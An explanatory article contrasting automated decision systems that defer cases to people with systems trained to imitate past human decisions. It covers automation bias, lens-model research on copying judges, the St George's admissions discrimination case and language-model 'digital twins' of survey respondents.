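# Automated systems that consult people and automated systems that imitate them

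## What the two designs are and how they differ

Automated decision systems are computer programs that handle cases people used to handle one at a time, such as insurance claims, X-ray images, job applications and lane changes in a car. Nearly all of them rely on human judgement. A designer can have the program refer some cases to a person while it runs, or train it beforehand on people's past decisions so that it outputs its best estimate of what a person would decide.

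A consulting system stops and asks a person, while an imitating system outputs the decision it predicts a person would make. The maker of either can truthfully say that the product relies on human judgement, but only a consulting system has a person consider the case at hand.

### The steps of each design

At an insurer's claims desk, for example, a consulting system detects that a claim is doubtful, perhaps because the model's confidence score is low or because two documents disagree. It then shows a clerk the claim with the context the clerk needs, requests a decision, acts on the answer and records it. Passing a case to a person in this way is called deferral.

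A system that consults people has to detect which cases need a person, and designers tend to take this step for granted. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, lists the belief that systems will hand over unusual cases among the "flawed assumptions" in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A program may register high uncertainty and still continue because nobody built a mechanism for handing over the case. As an example of a proper handover, the EDPS describes a welfare program that alerts an operator when income records conflict with what an applicant declared and, where necessary, transfers the case.

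An imitating system has fewer steps. Its developers collect past decisions, each with the information on file at the time. They fit a model to these decisions, which means adjusting the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the recorded decisions as often as possible. Then they run it on new cases, which it decides without consulting anyone. The model can use only what the files contain. If an experienced clerk telephoned claimants and listened for hesitation but recorded only "refused", the model's data include the refusal but not the reason for it.

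The two designs also differ in how errors spread. A clerk's mistake in a consulting system affects one claimant. If the clerk makes the mistake habitually and the training data includes it, an imitating system will repeat it on every similar claim.

A consulting system can also turn into an imitating one. *Human-controllable AI*, a 2025 paper on meaningful human control, describes consulting systems in which the program handles routine low-risk work, people judge the rest, and their feedback goes back into the model. Once stored, that feedback is a record of past human decisions, which is what an imitating system learns from. An insurer that retrains its system on its clerks' answers and defers to them a little less each year will end up with an imitating system, possibly without deciding to build one.

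### Decision labels and outcome labels

In machine learning, a label is the answer attached to a training example. A decision label records what a person decided, such as a radiologist's judgment that a scan is suspicious. If the label instead records what turned out to be true, for example that a biopsy found cancer, it is an outcome label. The two can conflict for the same patient.

An imitating system learns to predict a person's decision, *d*, from the case file, *x*. If it predicts *d* perfectly, it is wrong about the truth, *y*, in exactly the cases where the person was wrong. Developers normally test a model on labelled examples held back from training. If those labels are also the person's decisions, the test cannot reveal these errors, because a perfect imitator scores 100%.

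How much this matters depends on how good the judgments of the imitated people were. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that radiological tools learn to predict radiologists' diagnoses and that hate-speech filters learn to predict human annotations. For hard predictions, such as whether a comatose patient will recover, they do not treat experts' decisions as a gold standard, because past decisions in such cases are often mistaken.

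The obvious remedy is to train on outcomes, but a measurable outcome may be a poor stand-in for what matters. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a US health programme that used patients' predicted costs as a measure of their needs. Black patients often cost less than white patients with similar needs, so a model that predicts costs could put healthier white patients ahead of sicker Black ones.

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases the defendant beforehand. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that human decisions do not have this problem, since the record contains a decision in every case. This is an argument for decision labels, and probably a better one than convenience.

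De-Arteaga and colleagues propose a compromise in which the system learns from experts where they decide consistently and from outcomes elsewhere. On calls to a child-maltreatment hotline, the method improved precision for high-risk cases that the outcome labels had missed. It works only if agreement among experts is a sign that they are right. The experts may instead share a prejudice, and De-Arteaga and colleagues concede that no one can tell which is true from the data alone.

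### Where the person stands

The phrase "a human is involved" can describe quite different arrangements. A good way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the person does nothing.

When a person must approve every action, the program proposes each step and waits for a yes. This gives the person the most control but takes the most attention, because even trivial steps need approval. When the program defers only selected cases, the doubtful ones wait for a person and the rest go through without review. The person can therefore correct only the cases they receive, and how to select those cases is a research problem in its own right. When a person supervises and has the power to intervene, the program keeps going, and a mistake takes effect unless somebody notices it in time.

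*Building Symbiotic AI* (2025), a review of the EU's AI Act, uses the common distinction between a human "in the loop", who takes part in the decision, and a human "on the loop", who monitors the system and can step in. Monitoring is demanding, though it looks like the easier role. The European Data Protection Supervisor quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that operators must watch over a machine that was installed because it does the job better than they do.

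People can also have the formal power to intervene but be unable to use it in practice. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but according to the EDPS, they had heavy workloads and no clear guidance on when to do so, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) addresses such obstacles. It asks whether the job description states that operators may override, whether each shift has a maximum workload, and whether an operator can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. It adds that a system that needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into production until its owner has fixed it.

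The usual name for all of these systems, "human-in-the-loop", doesn't distinguish those run by the AI from those run by a person. In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, a position paper for the conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2025) argue that in many systems with that name, the person is in charge and the AI assists. They compare a video recommender with a prescribing aid. Users can correct the recommender, but it still chooses what to show. The prescribing aid warns a physician that oral steroids may be unwise for a diabetic patient with an injured knee, and the physician may change the prescription or may reply that treating the acute pain comes first. Without the AI, the physician would still treat the patient. Natarajan and colleagues would call this arrangement "AI-in-the-loop".

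On their account, how one should test a system depends on whether the AI or a person drives the decision. Accuracy is a reasonable measure if the AI does. If a person does, the test should measure what the person and the aid achieve together, such as patients' health. Errors can then come from the person misreading the output as well as from the data.

The argument is useful, but it relies on examples, and the authors do not count how many systems carry the wrong name. The line between the two designs also depends on how broadly one defines the task. The authors class fraud detection as automation, with people confirming what the AI flags, yet for the customer whose card is at stake, the person who confirms may well be the one who decides. They acknowledge in general terms that a narrow task like spotting drug interactions suits automation, while the diagnosis around it does not. *A Decoupled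 Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) finds that the boundary also shifts over time, as AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) move from assisting people to acting for them.

A consulting system is human-in-the-loop in Natarajan and colleagues' sense, because the program runs the process and gets help from a person. The term can be confusing because it also covers many systems in which people only label training data. An imitating system could therefore be accurately called human-in-the-loop even if no person is involved in the live case.

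A harder problem with sorting systems by who is in charge is that the physician has the final say but may not use it. The EDPS holds that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process has become equivalent to an automated one. The term for this in the literature is "quasi-automation".

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated system without checking other evidence. It leads to errors of commission, when people follow a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when they overlook a problem because the system did not flag it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, earlier research in aviation and task monitoring found both kinds of error, and the size of the effect seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to account for their decisions.

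Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) observed both forms in one experiment, reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*. They had 120 medical students prescribe for nine invented patients on a simulated hospital system. Each patient's list contained one drug that was plainly dangerous for that patient. In a third of the scenarios the software gave correct alerts, in a third it gave none, and in a third it gave no alert for the dangerous drug but warned against a safe one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference, which they could open with one click.

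The students missed the dangerous drug in 49.1% of scenarios without alerts, 8.3% with correct alerts and 77.8% with faulty ones. They withheld a safe drug in 7.4% of scenarios without alerts and in 64.3% when the software wrongly warned against it. Interruptions and longer case notes made no measurable difference.

Imperfect alerts could still help students catch dangerous drugs. If behaviour stayed the same at every failure rate, which is a large assumption, the software would have to fail in nearly six out of ten scenarios before students missed more dangerous drugs with it than without it. With safe drugs, correct alerts brought no significant benefit to offset the harm from false ones. The participants were students using a simulator, and the missing alert always came together with a false one, so they may have missed some errors more because they were distracted than because they trusted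 the software.

Automation bias is hard to measure outside a laboratory because agreement with a system is ambiguous. The EDPS reports that an audit of VioGén, the Spanish system that rates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. The officers may have deferred too much, or the system may usually have been right. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) uses a stricter measure in pathology, counting the cases in which someone first judges correctly and then switches to the system's wrong answer. This requires recording the person's judgement before they see the system's answer.

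Rates also depend on who is judging. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that a sample of the general public followed incorrect AI advice 9.0% of the time, compared with 3.9% for West Point cadets. The study's design could not test for omissions. The cadets were not correspondingly more likely to follow good advice, which suggests that teaching people to be wary does not by itself teach them to recognize when advice calls for wariness.

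### A worked example with 1,000 claims

In this invented example, an insurer receives 1,000 claims, 900 routine and 100 unusual. On routine claims, the machine and the clerk are each right 95% of the time. On unusual claims, the clerk is right 80% of the time. The imitating system is right only 60% of the time on those claims because it has few such examples to learn from.

| Arrangement | Errors on routine claims | Errors on unusual claims | Total |
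|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating system decides everything | 45 | 40 | 85 |
| Clerk decides the unusual claims | 45 | 20 | 65 |
| Clerk accepts the machine's suggestion unread on half of them | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Clerk accepts it unread on all of them | 45 | 40 | 85 |

In the third row, the clerk reads 50 of the 100 claims and gets 10 of them wrong. The machine's suggestion stands on the other 50 and is wrong on 20. This halves the benefit of consulting, but an observer who saw only that a clerk had signed off all 100 claims could not tell. In the last row, the insurer still pays the clerk's salary, but the error rate is the same as the imitating system's.

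A clerk who decided all 1,000 claims would also make 65 errors, so consulting matches the clerk's accuracy while the clerk reads only a tenth as much. A perfect imitator would make the same 65 errors as the clerk. Consulting does better in this example only because the imitator copies the clerk poorly where examples are scarce. This comparison also assumes that the consulting program recognises every unusual claim. If it misses 30 of the 100 and decides those itself, it gets 12 of them wrong and the clerk gets 14 of the other 70 wrong. The total then rises to 71 errors, even if the clerk reads every referred claim in full.

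### Accountability and liability

When one of those claims goes wrong, the claimant may want an explanation, or money, or both. Accountability is the duty to explain a decision and accept its consequences. Liability is legal responsibility for harm. Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, call the two "related but not identical", since accountable parties step forward to answer for harm and liable parties to compensate for it. Under strict liability, a company can owe compensation even if nobody has shown that it did anything wrong, so a victim may be paid without getting an explanation. Cooper and colleagues favour that rule when so many people contributed to a system that blame is hard to assign, because it moves the cost of bad luck from victims to those best able to prevent the harm.

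Cooper and colleagues, following the political scientist Mark Bovens, describe accountability as a relation between an actor who must justify a decision and a forum, such as a court, a regulator or the injured person, that can question the actor and sometimes impose sanctions. In a consulting system, the obvious actor is the clerk who gave the answer. The clerks whose old decisions trained an imitating system never saw the claim and could not explain why it was refused, so the forum has to question whoever chose the data, built the model or put it into use.

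The person who most obviously made a decision can also be a convenient one to blame. Cooper and colleagues warn that manufacturers escape liability by shifting blame to the human in the loop, and the EDPS similarly complains that operators serve as scapegoats. If a controller misses a critical alert, the EDPS would have investigators ask why the system let so many alerts pile up. A clerk with thirty seconds per claim and a manager who frowns on overrides has very little control over decisions that are nominally the clerk's responsibility.

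### Questions to put to any system

Six questions show which design an organisation is running, and how well. First, who made the decision, both in practice and on the organisation chart? Second, what information was it based on, and did the person have more than the machine, less, or only the machine's conclusion? Third, did a mistake affect only one case, or did it enter the training data and affect thousands? Fourth, who caught the errors, and how could anyone have found the ones that were missed? Fifth, what did the organisation record? The EDPS checklist calls for every override to be logged and analysed, but the unread approvals in the claims example are agreements, so a log of overrides would not include them. Sixth, who was accountable for the outcome, to whom, and did the accountable person have the power to change it?

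## Formulas that copy a judge: psychologists' diagnoses and medical school admissions

In the claims example, a perfect imitator made the same number of errors as the clerk it copied. An imperfect copy can make fewer, because some of a person's errors are random. The clerk may be tired, or may find a claim suspicious because the previous one was an obvious fraud. A formula that captures only how the clerk generally weighs the evidence should be right more often than the clerk. Psychologists tested this idea more than fifty years ago, and their results are still probably the best argument for imitating people instead of asking them.

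### Goldberg's 29 clinicians

*Man Versus Model of Man* (Goldberg, 1970) considers decisions whose outcomes nobody records reliably. For example, a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre rates each caller's risk but only occasionally learns what happened to them. Without outcomes, nobody can fit a formula to predict them. Goldberg asked whether a formula fitted to the psychologist's own ratings could be more accurate than those ratings. He thought it might, because a clinician "has his days", when boredom, fatigue or illness leads him to rate the same case differently.

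To check, he needed a task for which he did have the answers. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected the test profiles of 861 psychiatric patients from seven US hospitals and clinics, which had diagnosed each patient as clearly psychotic or clearly neurotic. Each profile had 11 scores from the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, a long questionnaire about symptoms and attitudes. Meehl had 29 clinical psychologists rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. Meehl chose this task because clinicians believed that the diagnosis depended on patterns among the scores, which a simple weighted sum ought to miss.

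Goldberg then built a model of each clinician by linear regression, which finds the weights that bring a weighted sum of the scores as close as possible to a given set of numbers. The numbers here were the clinician's ratings, and the hospitals' diagnoses played no part. Goldberg was therefore training on decision labels and testing on something close to outcome labels. (The diagnoses were human judgements too, but the people who made them had more information than the 11 scores.)

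Goldberg measured accuracy by validity, the correlation between predictions and the actual diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. The average clinician had a validity of 0.28 and the average model 0.31. Of the 29 models, 25 were more accurate than the clinician they copied, and none was worse by more than about 0.01. The best clinician scored 0.39 and the best model 0.43. To check whether the models did better only because they were tested on the same profiles they were fitted to, he also fitted them to a tenth of the profiles and compared model and clinician on the other nine-tenths. The model was still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

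The gain was consistent but small. A validity of 0.28 accounts for about 8% of the variation in diagnoses, and 0.31 for about 10%. A formula derived from the actual diagnoses did much better, reaching 0.44 by adding three of the test scores and subtracting two others. An organisation that has outcomes on record would therefore miss most of the available improvement if it copied its experts instead. Goldberg accepted this and proposed the method only for cases where outcomes are missing.

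Goldberg also averaged all 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. The average had a validity of 0.35, higher than that of a model of a typical clinician, and a model of the average did slightly worse, at 0.33. However, all 29 clinicians had to read every profile to produce the average. Goldberg expected most workplaces to decide on cost, because a formula costs almost nothing to run and a clinician would have to be substantially more accurate to justify the salary.

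### Why a copy can beat the original

Psychologists explain Goldberg's result with the lens model, which splits a judge's accuracy into separate parts. It compares two weighted sums of the same cues, meaning the pieces of information available, such as the test scores. One sum has the weights that best predict the judge's ratings, and the other has the weights that best predict the truth. The judge's validity is then:

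G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

- **G** is the correlation between the two weighted sums. It is high if the judge gives the cues roughly the right relative weights.
- **Re** is the correlation between the truth and the weighted sum that best predicts it. It measures how much a weighted sum of these cues can reveal at all. The "e" stands for environment.
- **Rs** is the correlation between the judge's ratings and the weighted sum that best predicts them. It measures how closely the judge sticks to a fixed set of weights. The "s" stands for subject.
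- **C** is the correlation between what the two sums leave unexplained. It is positive if the judge picks up something true that a weighted sum misses, such as a telling pattern of scores.

A model of the judge always applies the same weights. Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann explain in *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (2013) that replacing a judge with such a model amounts to setting Rs to 1. The second term of the equation then disappears, because √(1−1²) is zero, and the model's validity is G·Re.

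Take a judge with G = 0.7, Re = 0.5 and Rs = 0.75, and suppose first that C is zero. The judge's validity is 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.26, and the model's is 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35. The judge's validity is a quarter lower because the judge applies the weights inconsistently. To match the model, the judge needs enough insight that the weighted sum lacks for the second term of the equation to add the missing 0.0875. Since √(1−0.5²) × √(1−0.75²) is about 0.57, C must be at least about 0.15.

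Judges seldom have a C that high. Kaufmann and colleagues report an average C of 0.08 in earlier research, which would bring this judge up to only 0.31. Goldberg's clinicians had almost the same figures as the invented judge, with an average G of 0.68, Re of 0.46, Rs of 0.77 and C of 0.08.

In one of Goldberg's seven groups of patients, however, the clinicians clearly did better than the models. For these 181 people, the average clinician had a validity of 0.20 and the average model 0.13. G was only 0.24, so the clinicians' weights suited these patients badly, but C was 0.19, so the clinicians were noticing something real in the profiles that the models could not include because no weighted sum could express it. This kind of information is the main thing an organisation could lose when it stops asking people.

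Researchers often call Rs "consistency", which is slightly misleading. A clinician who applied a complicated rule the same way every time would also have a low Rs, because a weighted sum would predict the ratings poorly. A low Rs means that the formula will discard part of the judge's behaviour, but only C shows whether that part was worth keeping. Averaging the 29 clinicians' ratings cancelled much of the randomness, so Rs rose from 0.77 to 0.89, while C rose from 0.08 to 0.13. Copying the averaged ratings with a formula no longer helped, because they contained little noise to remove and the formula would discard more insight.

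### What the copy takes from the expert

The psychologist Robyn Dawes found the same effect in university admissions. In a 1971 study, he looked at graduate students whom the University of Oregon's psychology department had admitted between 1964 and 1967. Faculty members rated these students in 1969 on a scale from "dropped out in academic difficulty" to "outstanding". The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, while a model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. The committee had changed its rating scale from year to year, though, so Dawes could use only 23 of the 111 students to assess its judgement. With so few students, a correlation of 0.19 could easily have arisen by chance.

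Dawes also questioned what such a model learns from the expert. If it captures expertise, the expert's weights should be better than arbitrary ones. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes describes how he and Bernard Corrigan tested this on five data sets. For each one, they generated 10,000 formulas with random weights, fixing only whether a cue counted for or against. They also tried giving every cue the same weight. The table shows the average correlation with the correct answer.

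| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis (Goldberg's data) | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, as judged by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, as judged by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Later faculty ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

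Random weights did better than the models of the judges on three tasks and worse on two, and equal weights did better on all five. The judges' weights therefore contributed very little to the models' performance. People had to choose the relevant cues and know which way each one counts, for example that higher test scores favour an applicant. Any formula that used this information consistently did about as well.

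Dawes concludes that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study in which doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded the features they saw and rated the overall severity. The severity ratings had practically no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the recorded features did predict survival. A system that imitated the ratings would have learned practically nothing about survival, even though the same doctors had recorded features that predicted it.

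This weakens the case for imitating judges, but not the case for using formulas. Dawes thought the case for formulas was partly ethical. He describes overhearing a young woman complain that a university had rejected her on "mere numbers", without an interview. He thought a half-hour interview could not have shown what she was like either, and that it would be conceited of the interviewers to think it could.

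### When such models help

Later evidence is broader but less consistent. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 52 judgement tasks, from predicting stock prices to predicting violence in psychiatric wards. "Bootstrapping" is the field's name for replacing a judge with a model of that judge. The models were more accurate than the judges on 42 of the tasks, and the average gain in validity was 0.07 (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.13).

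Gains were largest when judgments were checked against an objective fact, such as a share price or a marathon time. They averaged 0.08 on those tasks and 0.03 on tasks where the standard was another person's opinion, although there were only four of the latter. Kaufmann and Wittmann had not expected this, because objective results normally give people clearer feedback to learn from. But they excluded studies in which judges received feedback during the task, so their average may not hold for people who regularly find out how their decisions turned out.

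It is unclear whether models improve more on novices or on experts. In the basic analysis, they improved on novices by 0.12 and on experts by 0.03, and the interval for experts included zero. After correction for measurement error and similar distortions, a smaller set of studies gave an estimated overall gain of 0.23, and experts seemed to benefit more than novices.

They also found no clear evidence that the field of work mattered, though the raw averages ranged from zero in medicine to 0.14 in psychology. The psychology figure comes mostly from one study, in which eight students guessed other people's questionnaire and exam scores and the models beat them by as much as 0.73. Without that study, and with the rest weighted by the number of judges, the average falls to about 0.02. In one of two studies of people who estimated IQ from inkblot tests, the models were worse than the people by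 0.14 to 0.19, and in the other they were better by 0.05. There was no difference between the models and the people on four weather-forecasting tasks.

In 1979, Dawes knew of only one published study in which models of judges failed to beat the judges themselves. In that study, 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers classified 74% of the firms correctly, on average, and the models of them 72%. Goldberg noticed that some of the financial ratios had very lopsided distributions. After he rescaled those ratios and refitted the models, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied. The ratio of assets to liabilities alone classified 80% of the firms correctly.

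The lens model implies that copying should help when the judge is erratic, has roughly the right weights and notices little that the formula leaves out. Before adopting a copy, an organisation can measure how erratic its experts are, because calculating Rs requires only their past decisions. But G, Re and C all require the true outcomes, and Goldberg recommended copying precisely where those are missing, so the organisation cannot check whether its experts are right.

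### The program at St George's

In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London had about 12 applicants for each of its 150 places. It interviewed roughly a quarter of them and made offers to about 70% of those it interviewed. Staff used the standard national application form to choose whom to interview. Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff, wrote a program to take over that first stage.

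*A Blot on the Profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), summarised what followed. Franglen wanted to save the selectors work, and he and others hoped that a program would also end inconsistencies in how they treated applicants. This was essentially Goldberg's argument, and a respectable one. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices, wrote a program to do the same and adjusted it until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. Goldberg's models had an average correlation of 77% with the clinicians they imitated. By 1982, the program did all the initial selection.

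One habit the program reproduced was a preference for white men. The application form recorded sex but did not ask about race, so the program inferred race from the applicant's surname and place of birth. It gave women and people it classed as non-European lower scores than their academic records warranted, and the score decided who got an interview. According to *A Blot on the Profession*, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or race. If three-quarters of applicants got no interview, those 60 would be about one in 25 of the people refused.

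People still conducted the interviews, but they could not correct these errors because they never saw the applicants whom the program had marked down. Dawes knew of four American universities that used formulas in a similar way in the 1970s, to screen applicants before people chose among those above a cut-off. The formula's result is final for everyone below the cut-off, so this arrangement is less cautious than it looks.

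### How two lecturers exposed it

Two senior lecturers at St George's, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke and the clinical pharmacologist Joe Collier, reported the program in December 1986 to the Commission for Racial Equality, which enforced Britain's Race Relations Act. Earlier that year, they had published a comparison of the surnames on the final examination lists of London's medical schools. It suggested that discrimination was common.

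St George's did not stand out as an offender in that comparison. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, and Times Higher Education's *Figure it out* later observed that, on the face of it, the school had no problem. But if many more people from ethnic minorities applied to St George's than to Westminster, it could turn some of them away unfairly and still admit more. Nobody could compare those who applied with those who got in, because the application form did not record ethnicity. The Commission recommended that the form require applicants to state their ethnic origin, so that schools could show they were not penalising it.

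In February 1988, the Commission found that the school had practised racial and sexual discrimination. It could have served a formal notice ordering the school to stop, but chose not to. The school had cooperated, and according to the parliamentary record (Hansard, *St George's Medical School*), it accepted that the allegations were proven and had revised its admissions procedures. It also tried to contact people it might have wronged, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected.

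The Commission held the institution responsible and did not accept the computer as an excuse for its staff. It criticised the staff because many did not know what the program contained and those who did had failed to report the bias. It placed much of the responsibility on Franglen, who wrote the program. It also recorded that the program's operator had told a superior about the problem, to no effect. The Commission concluded that everyone involved in selection has a duty to find out what such a program contains, and that no one should have sole responsibility for any stage.

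After 1982, the selectors whose habits the program copied could not explain a particular refusal, just as clerks could not explain the decisions of a claims system trained to imitate their old ones. The Commission in effect told the staff that by using the program they had become responsible for explaining it.

### Why the program was easier to convict than a panel

Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program only reflected bias already in the system. The panel had presumably been marking down women and minority applicants for years but had never written a rule for doing so. Franglen's program contained that rule in a form other people could read.

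Where no such rule exists, researchers have to infer discrimination from large numbers of decisions. McManus used 92,676 applications to British medical schools, from 18,943 candidates in 1996 and 1997, to show that applicants from ethnic minorities were at a disadvantage after he allowed for other differences. Such estimates can vary widely. The Independent reported two surveys on the same day, one of which found white applicants about one and a half times as likely to get a place, while the other found them up to five times as likely among applicants with similar grades. Neither method can show that a particular applicant lost her place because of her name. With a program, an investigator can remove the penalty, score everybody again and see who would have got an interview.

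Prejudice is also easier to correct in a written rule than in a committee, where an organisation may struggle to establish that it exists. The organisation can delete a weight from a formula, although this may not be enough if another item on the form, such as place of birth, carries much of the same information.

These advantages depend on the rule being legible and on someone reading it. The program chose interviewees from 1982 to 1986, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 43*. Its rule could be read throughout that time, but it came to light only because two lecturers were willing to report their own employer. A large neural network has no line that subtracts points for a surname, so an investigator would have to submit pairs of applications that differ only in the surname and compare the results. Similar complaints about hiring software are now before the courts.

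### What copying removes and what it keeps

Psychologists had foreseen the failure at St George's. Goldberg quotes a 1965 book by Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who favoured letting a computer reproduce an institution's decisions. They argued that this would remove lapses of attention and, if several judges supplied the examples, the judges' individual quirks. They added that if the judges had "common misconceptions", the computer would reproduce them too. The other selectors' opinions tend to cancel out one selector's dislike of a particular school, but not a prejudice that they all share.

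In the lens model, copying a judge raises Rs to 1 and leaves G unchanged. The copy loses the judge's inconsistency, which lowers Rs, but keeps the judge's biases, which are wrong weights and lower G. At St George's, even G would have been hard to estimate, because the school tested the program against the panel's gradings and not against how well students later did. By that standard the bias counted as accuracy, and the program would have agreed less with the panel if Franglen had removed the penalty for non-European names.

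Removing the inconsistency can also make the bias more decisive. Suppose a panel has an Rs of 0.75, as in the worked example, with the rest of its variation purely random, and that it marks down applicants with non-European names by 0.3 standard deviations of its scores. If two applicants differ only in that one has a non-European name, the panel's random variation will still put that applicant ahead about 37% of the time. A program with the same weights and no randomness will never do so. The program applies the full penalty to every applicant with a non-European name, but the error does not grow from one decision to the next because each application is a separate case. It can grow when a system acts on the results of its own earlier choices.

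## Language models that predict what a particular person would choose

Goldberg could copy a clinician only because that clinician had rated 861 patients in the same way, and the copy could do nothing but rate more patients. By contrast, a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, will answer almost any question as a particular person if it has enough information about them. This includes questions the person has never been asked. Researchers call this kind of imitation of one person a digital twin, and companies already sell twins to clients who would otherwise survey people.

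### How developers build a twin

The simplest method is to paste a person's interview or survey answers into the model's instructions and tell it to answer as that person. This does not change the model. Developers can instead fine-tune the model by continuing its training on the person's writing, such as years of emails. Fine-tuning can use more text than the instructions can hold, but afterwards it is very hard to tell which email, if any, influenced a particular answer.

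Much of the later debate starts from *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), in which Park, Zou and colleagues built language-model twins of 1,052 American adults. An automated interviewer spoke with each person for about two hours, beginning with their life story and moving on to subjects such as race and experiences of arrest. The participants then filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances, took a personality test and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later, they repeated the survey, test and games.

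The model received a participant's interview transcript and had to predict their survey answers. The transcript contained the answer to about one question in ten, even though the researchers had removed survey questions that duplicated the interview. For another four in ten, it contained information the model could use to infer the answer. For example, a participant who mentioned being a full-time student probably had no supervisor at work.

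### What "85% accurate" means

The first version of the study, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, became known for a figure of 85%. This is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers that the twins got right:

normalised accuracy = the twin's agreement with the person ÷ the person's agreement with their own answers two weeks later

If a twin matches 68 of a person's 100 answers, and the person repeats only 80 of them two weeks later, the twin's normalised accuracy is 68/80, or 85%. This adjustment is meant to avoid penalising a twin for failing to predict answers that the person does not give consistently. It is reasonable, but the resulting scores make twins look better than they are. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), twins based only on demographic facts already had a normalised accuracy of about 70%.

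In 2026, Park and colleagues revised the study and ran the twins again on a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. The revision reports raw agreement, so readers can compare it with the last column below, which divides each average by 79.5%.

| Source of the answers | Agreement with the person's first answers | Normalised |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The sample's most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
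| Twin given demographic facts only | 60.4% | 76% |
| Twin given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone scores 75% after normalisation, without using information about any individual. It might be fairer to say that the best of these twins scored two-thirds of the way from that baseline to the participants' own consistency.

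A twin can score above 100%, so a score of 100% would not mean perfection. Suppose a woman gives her usual answer to a yes-or-no question 88% of the time and the other answer at random times. She will agree with herself two weeks later 0.88² + 0.12² of the time, or 79%. A twin that always gave her usual answer would match her 88% of the time, and dividing 88% by 79% gives a normalised accuracy of about 112%. The twin would do better than she does because it leaves out her inconsistency, just as Goldberg's formulas outperformed his clinicians by leaving out theirs.

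The twins did poorly at predicting what people did with money. In the economic games, the twins with the most information had an average error of 0.29, compared with 0.27 for twins with only demographic facts, 0.28 for predicting the sample average for everyone, and 0.39 for random guessing. The participants' own choices two weeks later differed from their first choices by only 0.21, so more accurate predictions were possible. Interviews and questionnaires record how people describe themselves, which apparently is little help in predicting how they will behave when a choice costs them money.

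### Twins facing unfamiliar questions

In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to build digital twins of about 2,000 Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and had the twins answer the same questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as how willing people were to share an article or apply for a job.

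For each outcome, the researchers calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and those of the people they imitate, which is high when people with higher answers have twins with higher answers. It averaged 0.20 for the full twins and 0.15 for twins given only 14 demographic facts. The researchers also measured how close each twin's answer was to the person's on the response scale. The full twins scored 74.8% and the demographic twins 74.6%, a difference that could easily be chance. A model with no information about the person scored 73.4%, and random answers scored 62.9%.

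The two measures can diverge because twins' answers may put people in the right order and still be wrong for each person. Peng and colleagues give the example of two people who rate their lack of control over life at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, while full twins might answer 3 and 5. The full twins' answers are in the right order but still one point off for each person. That would be enough to choose which of the two to send a leaflet, but not to report what either thinks.

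The twins also differed consistently from the people they were meant to represent. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of their originals. The twins relied on demographic stereotypes, and they were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. Their answers showed more knowledge, better reasoning and greater acceptance of hiring by algorithm than their originals' answers did. An employer who consulted twins of its staff about automated hiring would therefore probably hear less opposition than from the staff themselves.

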